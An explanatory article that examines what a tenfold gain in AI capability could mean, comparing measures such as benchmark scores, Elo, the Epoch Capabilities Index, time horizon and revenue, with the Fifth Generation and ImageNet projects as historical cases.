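# Whether AI could become ten times more capable within a decade

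## What "ten times more capable" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict text. They have improved quickly, and people often ask whether AI could become ten times more capable within ten years. The answer depends on the measure of capability. AI has already improved tenfold within about a year on some measures, but "ten times" has no meaning on others.

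Some of these measures refer to the training of large language models, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a word. At every point, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it is still a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A human rater or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Models that have learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering are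 called reasoning models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Forecasts that name no measure

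Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has for years forecast how many times smarter than humans AI will become. In 2017 he told a telecommunications conference that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, according to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. By October 2023 he was predicting that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, according to Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*. He has also predicted that AI will be 10,000 times as intelligent as humans in about 20 years, according to a report in Entrepreneur.

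In June 2024, Masayoshi Son halved his earlier timeline. He told SoftBank's annual meeting that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024). In 2026 he expected superintelligence within two years but, according to Quartz (2026), described it only as "exponentially smarter than all of us".

None of these forecasts includes a unit. The IQ version at least uses a known scale, but multiples of an IQ score have no meaning. Test designers set the average at 100 by convention, so 1,000 times the average is 100,000. If they had set it at zero, which would have worked just as well, 1,000 times the average would be zero.

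The baseline also changed between Son's 2023 and 2024 forecasts for 2030, from all of humanity to one person. If intelligence adds up across people the way hours of labour do, ten times all of humanity is some eighty billion times one person, and the forecast shrank enormously. If it does not add up, nobody can say whether the forecast shrank at all. *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), a message to shareholders, repeats the figure of ten thousand without a measure. It also claims that superintelligent AI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their present level, which anyone could check because accidents can be counted and the count has a true zero.

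### The arithmetic of a tenfold gain

If capability is measured by something countable, a tenfold increase in ten years requires growth of about 26% a year. A quantity that grows by the same factor g every year grows tenfold in ten years if g^10 = 10, which gives g = 10^(1/10) ≈ 1.259. This is equivalent to doubling about every 36 months, since a tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings and 120 months / 3.32 ≈ 36 months.

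A tenfold gain in a decade is slow by the standards of computing. In *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), puts Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, at a doubling every 18 months. At that pace a quantity grows about a hundredfold in ten years, and a tenfold gain takes only half as many doublings. If intelligence were a quantity that could double, Son's path from ten times human intelligence in 2030 to 10,000 times in 2035 would be far steeper, with a thousandfold rise in five years, or one doubling every six months.

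### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether "ten times" means anything depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, do not show how far apart the runners were. An interval scale also allows gaps to be compared, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30. Multiples make sense only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Length, time and money are measured on ratio scales.

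Changing the units is a good test of whether a ratio is meaningful. In Celsius, the number for a 30°C day is ten times that for a 3°C day. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 86 and 37.4 degrees, a ratio of 2.3. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.1, and only this ratio reflects anything physical. By contrast, ten metres is ten times one metre in feet, miles or any other unit of length.

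There is a strong case that AI capability has no ratio scale, and perhaps not even a proper interval scale. A test result is connected to capability by two links, one from the score to the skill that the test samples, and another from that skill to what people mean by a capable system. Even if both links are fairly loose, a system that scores higher is probably better. But a claim about how many times better it is needs both links to be almost exactly proportional. A learner who makes two faults in a driving test is very likely a better driver than one who makes twenty, but few people would call the first ten times as good. The number of faults is on a ratio scale, but it tracks driving skill only roughly.

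Intelligence could one day have a scale on which "ten times" is meaningful, as temperature now does. Thermometers ranked hot and cold for about two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose an absolute temperature scale in 1848. Intelligence has no comparable theory so far. Until it does, a forecaster who wants to be exact has to replace "capable" with a quantity that people can measure, and the candidate quantities differ a good deal.

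| Measure | What it records | What "ten times" means on it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of test questions a system gets right | A score ten times as high; possible only from 10% or below |
| Error rate | Share of questions it gets wrong | One error where there were ten |
| Elo rating | Wins and losses against rivals, with an arbitrary zero | Nothing |
| Bradley–Terry strength | The same wins and losses, expressed as odds | Ten times the odds of beating any given rival |
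| Epoch Capabilities Index | One number from many benchmarks, with an arbitrary zero | Nothing |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts unseen text | A tenth of the loss; probably out of reach for ordinary text |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time | Tasks ten times as long |
| Price for fixed performance | Cost of reaching a given level of ability | The same work for a tenth of the money |
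| Revenue | Sales of AI products | Ten times the sales |

### Test scores, error rates and winning odds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores near zero or the maximum hide real differences between systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Its later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles.

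Even in the middle of the scale, the ratio between two scores depends on where one puts zero. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%. Suppose a model improves from 28% to 55%. Its raw score has roughly doubled, but its share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score has risen tenfold, from 4% to 40%.

"Ten times more capable" can also mean making a tenth as many errors. A model that improves from 50% correct to 95% has not quite doubled its score, but its error rate has fallen from 50% to 5%. For a user who must check every answer, the error rate may well be the better guide. It also matters a great deal in long jobs. If a system has an independent 1% chance of failing at each of 100 steps, it completes the whole job 37% of the time. With a tenth of the errors, it does so 90% of the time, so a tenfold gain on one measure is a gain of about two and a half times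 on the other. Mistakes in some benchmarks also limit how much improvement can be measured. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model will appear to err 2% of the time, and nobody could observe a fall from 5% to 0.5%.

Competitions offer a neater solution. The Elo system, which comes from chess, assigns each player a rating S such that the probability of A beating B is

1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

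The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 3,000 is not meaningfully "twice" a rating of 1,500. But the same results fit an equivalent formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. This scale has a true zero, since a player with zero strength never wins. Ten times the strength means ten times the odds against every opponent, which is equivalent to a gain of 400 Elo points. A player who used to win one game in eleven against some rival would now win half, and one who used to win half would now win ten in eleven.

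In chess, the odds of winning come close to what people mean by being good at the game. Most work has no opponent. When people compare two AI systems by voting on which gave the better answer, one system could win ten votes out of eleven by being slightly better every time, because the votes show how often it is preferred, not by how much.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious attempt to put general ability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, often within months, so old and new models rarely have many tests in common. Ho and colleagues developed a way to combine results from different tests using item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

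The core is one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the order reverses, with 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

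A program estimates C, D and α, which nobody observes directly, by looking for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. For the original paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. The current version of the index uses a Bayesian method to produce a range of plausible values for each model, and the published value is their average.

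The equation contains only the difference between C and D, multiplied by α, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. For the public index, Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. GPT-5 is 1.46 times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 1.15 times as capable on the second.

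Forecasts of a tenfold gain give rather absurd results, because the date depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the original scale. If that continued in a straight line, a model with ten times GPT-5's score would arrive after about 43 years. On the public scale, the same models improving at the same speed would take about a century to reach ten times GPT-5's score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves.

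Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gap should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the spacing between models depends partly on the S-shaped curve in the equation, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. A different curve could keep the models in much the same order while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. Unlike with Elo, a given number of points also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by ten takes about 29 ECI points on WeirdML and 11 on ARC-AGI. The index is an interval scale at best, but it is still useful for identifying which models lead and, with care, whether progress has changed pace.

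### Prediction error and the logarithm of resources

Pretraining loss avoids the choice of benchmarks. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better, and the scale has a true zero, at which the model would be certain of every token and always right. But no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 2.0 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14% on a typical guess. A tenth of that loss corresponds to about 82%, and no amount of intelligence lets a reader guess the next word of a stranger's letter that reliably. Researchers can estimate the unavoidable part of the loss and subtract it. The remainder could then fall tenfold, but the size of the fall would depend on the estimate.

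Altman's *Three Observations* proposes instead that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. If we treat this as a formula and, for simplicity, count only training compute, R, in FLOP, then intelligence is I = log10(R). A model with R = 10^25 has I = 25. Ten times the compute raises I to 26, a gain of 4%. Raising I tenfold, to 250, would take 10^250 FLOP, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80.

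If we count the same compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, the model has R = 10 and therefore I = 1. Ten times the resources gives I = 2, which doubles its intelligence. Ten times the intelligence now needs 10^10 units, or 10^34 FLOP, which is a billion times the original compute. That is still immense, but far less than 10^250 FLOP, even though only the unit of counting has changed.

In both versions, ten times the resources adds exactly one to I, so the change of unit doesn't affect the size of a step. Taken literally, Altman's logarithm therefore puts intelligence on an interval scale, where it makes sense to say "one step more" but not "ten times more". He also argues that the economic value of steady steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which is why he expects investment to keep rising. If he is right, a modest number of steps could bring a tenfold gain in value, but that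 gain would be in money, which is already measured on a ratio scale.

### Time, price and revenue

Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time has a true zero, so a system that moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks has literally made a tenfold gain. Time horizon also reflects useful work more closely than most test scores do. But it depends on the choice of tasks, the skill of the people who provide the human times, and the failure rate a user can accept.

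Also, a time horizon ten times as long may not mean ten times the ability. If time horizon measured ability directly, a model that doubled its predecessor's time horizon would add as much ability as all previous AI progress combined. The same progress looks very different on the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon, so a tenfold gain would be about 17 points, enough to take a model from 150 to 167. Neither measure gives the true picture, but time horizon has the advantage that a tenfold forecast can be tested.

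Price is an even simpler measure. According to Altman, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He cites the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold fall each year, a fixed sum would buy ten times as much AI after one year and ten billion times as much after ten. This may help explain his forecast that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone in 2025, since the world has a little over eight billion people. But a lower price lets people use more of the ability that models already have, and if one copy of a model cannot solve a problem, ten thousand copies may not solve it either. Price per token can also mislead, because reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer.

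Revenue has the clearest zero of all the measures, and it has lately grown the fastest of those backed by firm accounts. Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Better models surely account for part of the rise, because customers pay for work that older models could not do. But sales also depend on how many companies have heard of the product, what rivals charge and how much computing power the seller can obtain. According to the company's filing, price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen by about 52% instead of 47%, with the same models on sale.

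## Two earlier decades: Japan's Fifth Generation computers and image recognition

Between 1982 and 1992 the Japanese government funded a new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation, which its planners hoped would reason, translate and hold conversations. Its engineers measured their progress in reasoning steps per second. Between 2010 and 2017 research groups competed in an annual contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet with the fewest mistakes. Both measures have a true zero, so a tenfold gain has an exact meaning on each, and both improved by more than ten times. But only the image contest's measure came close to the ability people wanted.

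### The plan for a fifth generation

In the 1970s people sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of circuits. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a fifth generation that would work on different principles. From 1979 a committee held more than a hundred meetings to choose them, according to JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), the journal of the non-profit computing centre that ran the study. Japanese industry had done well by catching up with foreign technology, and the ministry now wanted to make a scientific contribution, even if the project might fail.

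In April 1982 the ministry and eight electronics companies opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in a Tokyo high-rise. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted on researchers under 35. In *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) describe about forty of them that August, sitting at long tables in one room with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere.

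The project's ambitions far exceeded its equipment. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reports that Fuchi's targets for the 1990s included a typewriter that took dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a scanner that could tell 100,000 pictures apart, and a machine that translated Japanese with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired ICOT's main committee, went further, predicting that the systems' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*).

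Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that faster computers should transform life as faster travel had. People walk at about four miles an hour, cars travel at about forty and jets at about four hundred, and each tenfold step transformed how people live. But travellers benefit directly from speed, while a faster computer translates better only if its method of translation can use the extra speed.

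### Reasoning steps per second

The committee had chosen its method early. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computers, and logic programming as the way to provide it.

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the system searches them for an answer, whereas in most programming languages the programmer writes instructions for the machine to follow in order. Suppose the facts are that Hanako is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui, and the rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Yui's grandparent, the system finds the rule whose conclusion fits the question, replaces the question with the rule's two conditions, and finds a fact to satisfy each. That takes three logical inferences, one for the rule and one for each fact. ICOT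 began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second.

The committee's target was a prototype with about a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. The project's first machine, a workstation called the PSI, reached about 35,000. Its designers had only meant it to match the fastest existing logic programming system, which ran on a mainframe. The final target was therefore about 3,000 to 30,000 times faster than the PSI.

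The ministry spent about ¥54 billion over eleven years, one more than planned. That was about $330 million at the exchange rates JIPDEC used, less than the $450 million that the American press had reported at the start. According to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, annual spending rose from ¥0.4 billion in 1982 to ¥7.2 billion in 1991, when ICOT had 90 members and its contractors had another 500 people on the project.

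### A gain of four thousand times

The first tenfold gain came quickly. The PSI's successor, the PSI-II, made 330,000 inferences per second in a cabinet one sixth the size. These improvements came from denser chips, a better design and a better compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

Getting hundreds of processors to work together was harder, and Prolog was an obstacle. A Prolog system tries one rule at a time, and if that rule fails, it goes back and tries another. Processors working on the same problem would constantly have to undo each other's steps. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a language in which each rule starts with a test, called a guard. Once a rule passes its guard, the system commits to that rule and discards the alternatives, and each processor waits only for the data it needs. JIPDEC's journal calls this the project's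 most important invention. But programmers lost Prolog's automatic search and had to write their own when they needed it.

ICOT based its main language, KL1, on Ueda's design, and its industrial partners built five models of a Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) to run it. The largest had 512 processors and another had 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Most estimates of PIM's speed lie between 100 and 250 million steps per second. Tärnlund gave the low figure in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, adding that the steps might not be quite the same as the inferences in the original target. ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives the high figure, which counts "reductions", KL1's equivalent of an inference, on a very simple program that joins two lists.

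Feigenbaum returned to the subject with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), published after the machines' main tests. They put the measured speed at 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. That was about 4,300 times the speed of the first PSI, reached in about eight years. Speed had doubled about every eight months, which amounts to more than three successive tenfold gains in under a decade.

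Most of the gain came from adding processors. A single processor in the largest PIM performed 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second, roughly 9 to 17 times as many as the first PSI.

### What the speed did not bring

The project produced few of the hoped-for abilities. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that its applications were only demonstrations that no customer used in daily work. Uchida's account of ICOT's continued research after 1992 covers a database, a theorem prover, a legal reasoning system and tools for comparing genes, but no translator, dictation machine or picture reader. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1989 that the project had already veered away from advancing artificial intelligence, although computer scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States thought it was on track as a computing project.

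The theorem prover was the strongest evidence for the other side. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and it settled some open problems about quasigroups, algebraic structures whose multiplication tables resemble completed sudokus. This was a kind of expert reasoning, in a field where people could state every rule exactly. The legal reasoning program was less advanced. It used past cases and the penal code to work out possible judgments in a new case, but Uchida wrote that the research's ultimate goal was "still very far away".

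There are two likely reasons why so much speed brought so little ability. The first is that the work of searching grows exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. If ten rules could apply at every step, checking every chain of n steps takes about 10^n inferences. A machine 4,300 times as fast can therefore search chains only about 3.6 steps longer in the same time, because 10^3.6 is roughly 4,000. The gain is larger if the program can ignore useless rules, but people have to invent ways for it to do that.

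The other is that people had to write the knowledge down. The legal system needed more cases and rules, which ICOT's researchers found they could not supply without lawyers. For a knowledge base in biology, biologists drew hundreds of diagrams of chemical reactions, which then had to be translated into ICOT's language. Faster processors did not shorten this work. The problem was worse for everyday speech and pictures, because people recognise a voice or a cat without being able to state the rules they use.

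Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose work on parallel logic programming had influenced ICOT's change of language, judged the project more kindly. Shapiro (1992) wrote that it had reached its technological goals, and that its applications showed the approach to be practical but did not show "its conclusive superiority". He blamed the short time left for applications once the machines were ready, and said researchers had built the applications in an artificial setting instead of working with people who needed them. These reasons may well explain the lack of customers. They are less convincing for translation and speech, where the later successes came from programs that learned from examples, not logic programs.

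### How ordinary workstations caught up

The special hardware also lost its advantage. ICOT's main programs ran only on its own machines, which few people outside the project had. From 1993 a two-year follow-on project moved them to ordinary workstations by translating KL1 into C, a widely used programming language. Comparing Uchida's figures for the new version with those for ICOT's own machines shows the loss of advantage.

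| Machine | Processors | Steps per second, whole machine | Steps per second, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PSI | 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1 | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Largest PIM | 512 | about 250 million | 300,000–600,000 |
| Sun workstation, 1993 | 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| DEC workstation, 1993 | 1 | 3.7 million | 3.7 million |

One processor in a commercial DEC workstation did the work of 6 to 12 of the processors that ICOT's partners had designed specifically for this purpose. The units differ slightly, and part of the workstations' speed came from the new compiler. The full PIM was still faster than any single workstation, but about 70 of the DEC machines would in theory have matched its total speed.

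Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, had explained the economics a year earlier. A specialised processor can be better at its own task than a general one, but its makers have to recover its design cost from a small market. Sales of a mass-market processor pay for yearly improvements that eventually make it competitive even on tasks that do not suit it. According to Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, ICOT's own single processors became four times as fast every three years. If ordinary chips improved at that rate, a specialised chip that started out five times as fast would lose its advantage in about three and a half years, unless its makers could afford to redesign it.

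Stickel did not think the special machines had been a mistake for the research. In June 1992 no other suitable machine was available, and the dedicated processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones. But he attributed their lack of commercial appeal directly to the decision to specialise. Tick (1992), who had worked at the institute, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers agreed that uncompetitive hardware was the main failure. The ministry's assessment committee praised the results as research but found them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years.

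Later judgments are more favourable. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, credits the project with many results in parallel computing and with training a generation of Japanese researchers in fields that Japan had neglected. The project also prompted large research programmes in the United States and Europe. These benefits were real, but they were not the ones promised in the comparison with cars and jets.

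### The ImageNet contest

In 2009 Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues in the United States published ImageNet, a collection that grew to over 14 million photographs. Workers recruited over the internet sorted the photographs into more than 20,000 categories taken from WordNet, a dictionary database. An annual contest began in 2010. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, trained a program on them, and submitted the program's guesses for photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

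The main measure was top-five error. A program could name five categories for each picture, and its answer counted as wrong only if the official label was not among them. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on making image recognition programs run on simpler hardware, explains that most researchers preferred this measure because some categories, many of them breeds of dog, are hard even for people to tell apart.

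The winning error fell every year, from 28.2% in the first contest to 2.25% in the last, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
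| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The error rate fell by a factor of 12.5 in seven years, or about 30% a year. The share of correct answers rose only from 72% to 98%, a factor of less than 1.4, but the error rate was probably the more useful measure for anyone sorting a photo library.

### AlexNet

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used methods that vision researchers had refined for years. Programmers decided in advance what to measure in a picture, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A program then learned which combinations of measurements went with which category.

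AlexNet, the 2012 entry, learned both. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. The basic part of such a network is a filter, a small grid of numbers that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. A high total means the pattern in the filter, perhaps a vertical edge or a patch of green, is present at that spot. The next layer applies its own filters to these totals and so responds to combinations such as corners or textures. After several more layers, some parts of the network respond to faces or wheels.

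The filters started as random numbers, and training adjusted them, together with the rest of the network, to make the correct labels more probable, so nobody chose the patterns. Sliding the same filter over the whole picture also greatly reduces the number of parameters. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 numbers to learn. A unit with a separate connection to every pixel of the 224-by-224 input would need 150,528.

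Even so, AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, enough to memorise many of its training pictures instead of learning what they had in common. The large collection of labelled photographs reduced that risk. To reduce it further, the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and switched off random parts of the network during training so that no part could rely too heavily on another.

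Ordinary processors were too slow for the arithmetic, so the team used two Nvidia graphics chips sold for video games. To draw a game, a chip performs the same simple calculation for millions of pixels, many times a second. Sliding a filter across a picture is similar work. Each chip had 512 arithmetic units, the same number as the largest PIM had processors, though each unit was far simpler than a full processor. Training took five or six days.

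AlexNet had an error of 16.4% in 2012, while the best entry from any other team had about 26%, hardly different from the previous year's winner. Every later winner was a convolutional network or a combination of several, and the networks grew from AlexNet's eight layers to 152 in ResNet. AlexNet cut the winning error by a factor of about 1.6. Later winners cut it by a further factor of 7.3, so most of the gain came from developing the new method after it had first won.

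### Why the contest could not show another tenfold gain

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so after 2017 the score could grow by only another 2%. Another tenfold fall in the error rate would have taken it from 2.25% to 0.225%, or 225 mistakes in 100,000 pictures. But wrong labels limit this test, as they do other benchmarks, and three in a thousand could be enough to hide such a fall. Some photographs also show several objects, only one of which is the official answer, so at an error rate of 0.2% the contest would have measured how well a program predicted which one the labellers had chosen.

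The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017. A trained person makes errors on about 5% of the pictures, and ResNet had achieved a lower error rate in 2015. The contest covered only a fixed list of 1,000 categories, some of which most people have never learned to tell apart, so this result did not show that computers could see better than people.

Progress was also slower on closely related tasks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and the other organisers, reports that the classification error fell by a factor of 4.2 between 2010 and 2014. When programs also had to mark where the object was, the winning error fell only from 42.5% to 25.3%, a factor of 1.7. The tenfold gain was real, but it was limited to naming the main object in a photograph.

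### Whether the method came from elsewhere

AlexNet, a popular example of a breakthrough from outside its field, came only partly from outside. Neural networks are about as old as artificial intelligence. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Kunihiko Fukushima published a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1980, while working for the broadcaster NHK in Tokyo, the same city where the Fifth Generation committee was choosing logic programming. In 1989, three years before the Fifth Generation's planned end, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs in the United States trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. All of these researchers worked on machine intelligence, and Fukushima and LeCun worked on vision.

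But few vision researchers used neural networks for photographs in 2011. The networks had done well on small images such as digits, but most leading groups saw no reason to expect similar results on ordinary scenes, where hand-designed features worked better. AlexNet came from a group known for neural networks, and its method was unusual in the contest, though not in AI as a whole.

The chips are a better example of an outside contribution. Nvidia had developed them for video games and had opened them to other kinds of calculation only a few years before. Vision researchers had assembled the photographs in ImageNet, though they depended on cheap online labour to label them. AlexNet's three main ingredients therefore came from another industry, a neglected part of AI and the mainstream of computer vision.

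### Speed without ability, and ability from a neglected method

The Fifth Generation project shows that a tenfold gain in a chosen input may bring little gain in ability. Its engineers chose to increase inferences per second because they believed that intelligence consisted largely of inference. Their machines became as fast as they had predicted, but the speed did not produce the ability they had expected.

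Computing power still mattered. LeCun's postcode reader of 1989 had about 10,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 6,000 times as many. A network of AlexNet's size would have been far too slow to train on the computers of 1989, and no collection of photographs was large enough to train it. Computing power grew enormously in both periods. Convolutional networks could use more computing power and data to make fewer errors without anyone writing new rules, whereas a logic program on a faster machine still contained only the rules that people had given it. Growth in computing power or data is therefore a useful guide to future ability only if the method in use can turn it into better performance, and in 1982 nobody had shown that logic programming could do so for speech, pictures or translation.

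Stickel's argument about mass markets also applies to both cases. Only a small group of users paid for ICOT's processors, and general-purpose chips overtook them. AlexNet's chips were specialised too, but tens of millions of video game players had already paid for their development. The Fifth Generation's planners were right that machines with hundreds of processors would matter for AI. They expected to have to build those machines themselves, but the games industry built them.

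The contest results also show how badly a trend can fail when the method changes. The winning error fell about 9% from 2010 to 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. A forecaster who expected that rate to continue would have predicted an error of about 15% for 2017, nearly seven times the real figure, and a tenfold gain only in the 2030s. Two results are a weak basis for a trend, but forecasters had no better one, and the method AlexNet used to break the trend had been in print for more than twenty years. AlexNet is famous because it won, but most of the approaches that researchers ignored in 2011 have stayed obscure, so a neglected method is not necessarily a good bet.

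## The length of tasks AI can finish

Time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. It comes closer to measuring useful work than machine speed, which the Fifth Generation's engineers measured, or the one narrow skill that the ImageNet teams measured. METR, a non-profit research group, introduced it in March 2025 and publishes the best-known figures. The time horizon of the leading models now grows tenfold in about a year, so people who think tenfold gains in AI are already routine usually cite it.

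### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in software. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write graphics-chip code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

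The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked from the same instructions as the AI. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, which is twice the faster time and half the slower one.

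Next, the models attempt the same tasks, working as agents with software that lets them run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. METR now makes six runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

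ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for better models, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log2(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

A task's length is always measured by how long it takes a person, not the AI. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

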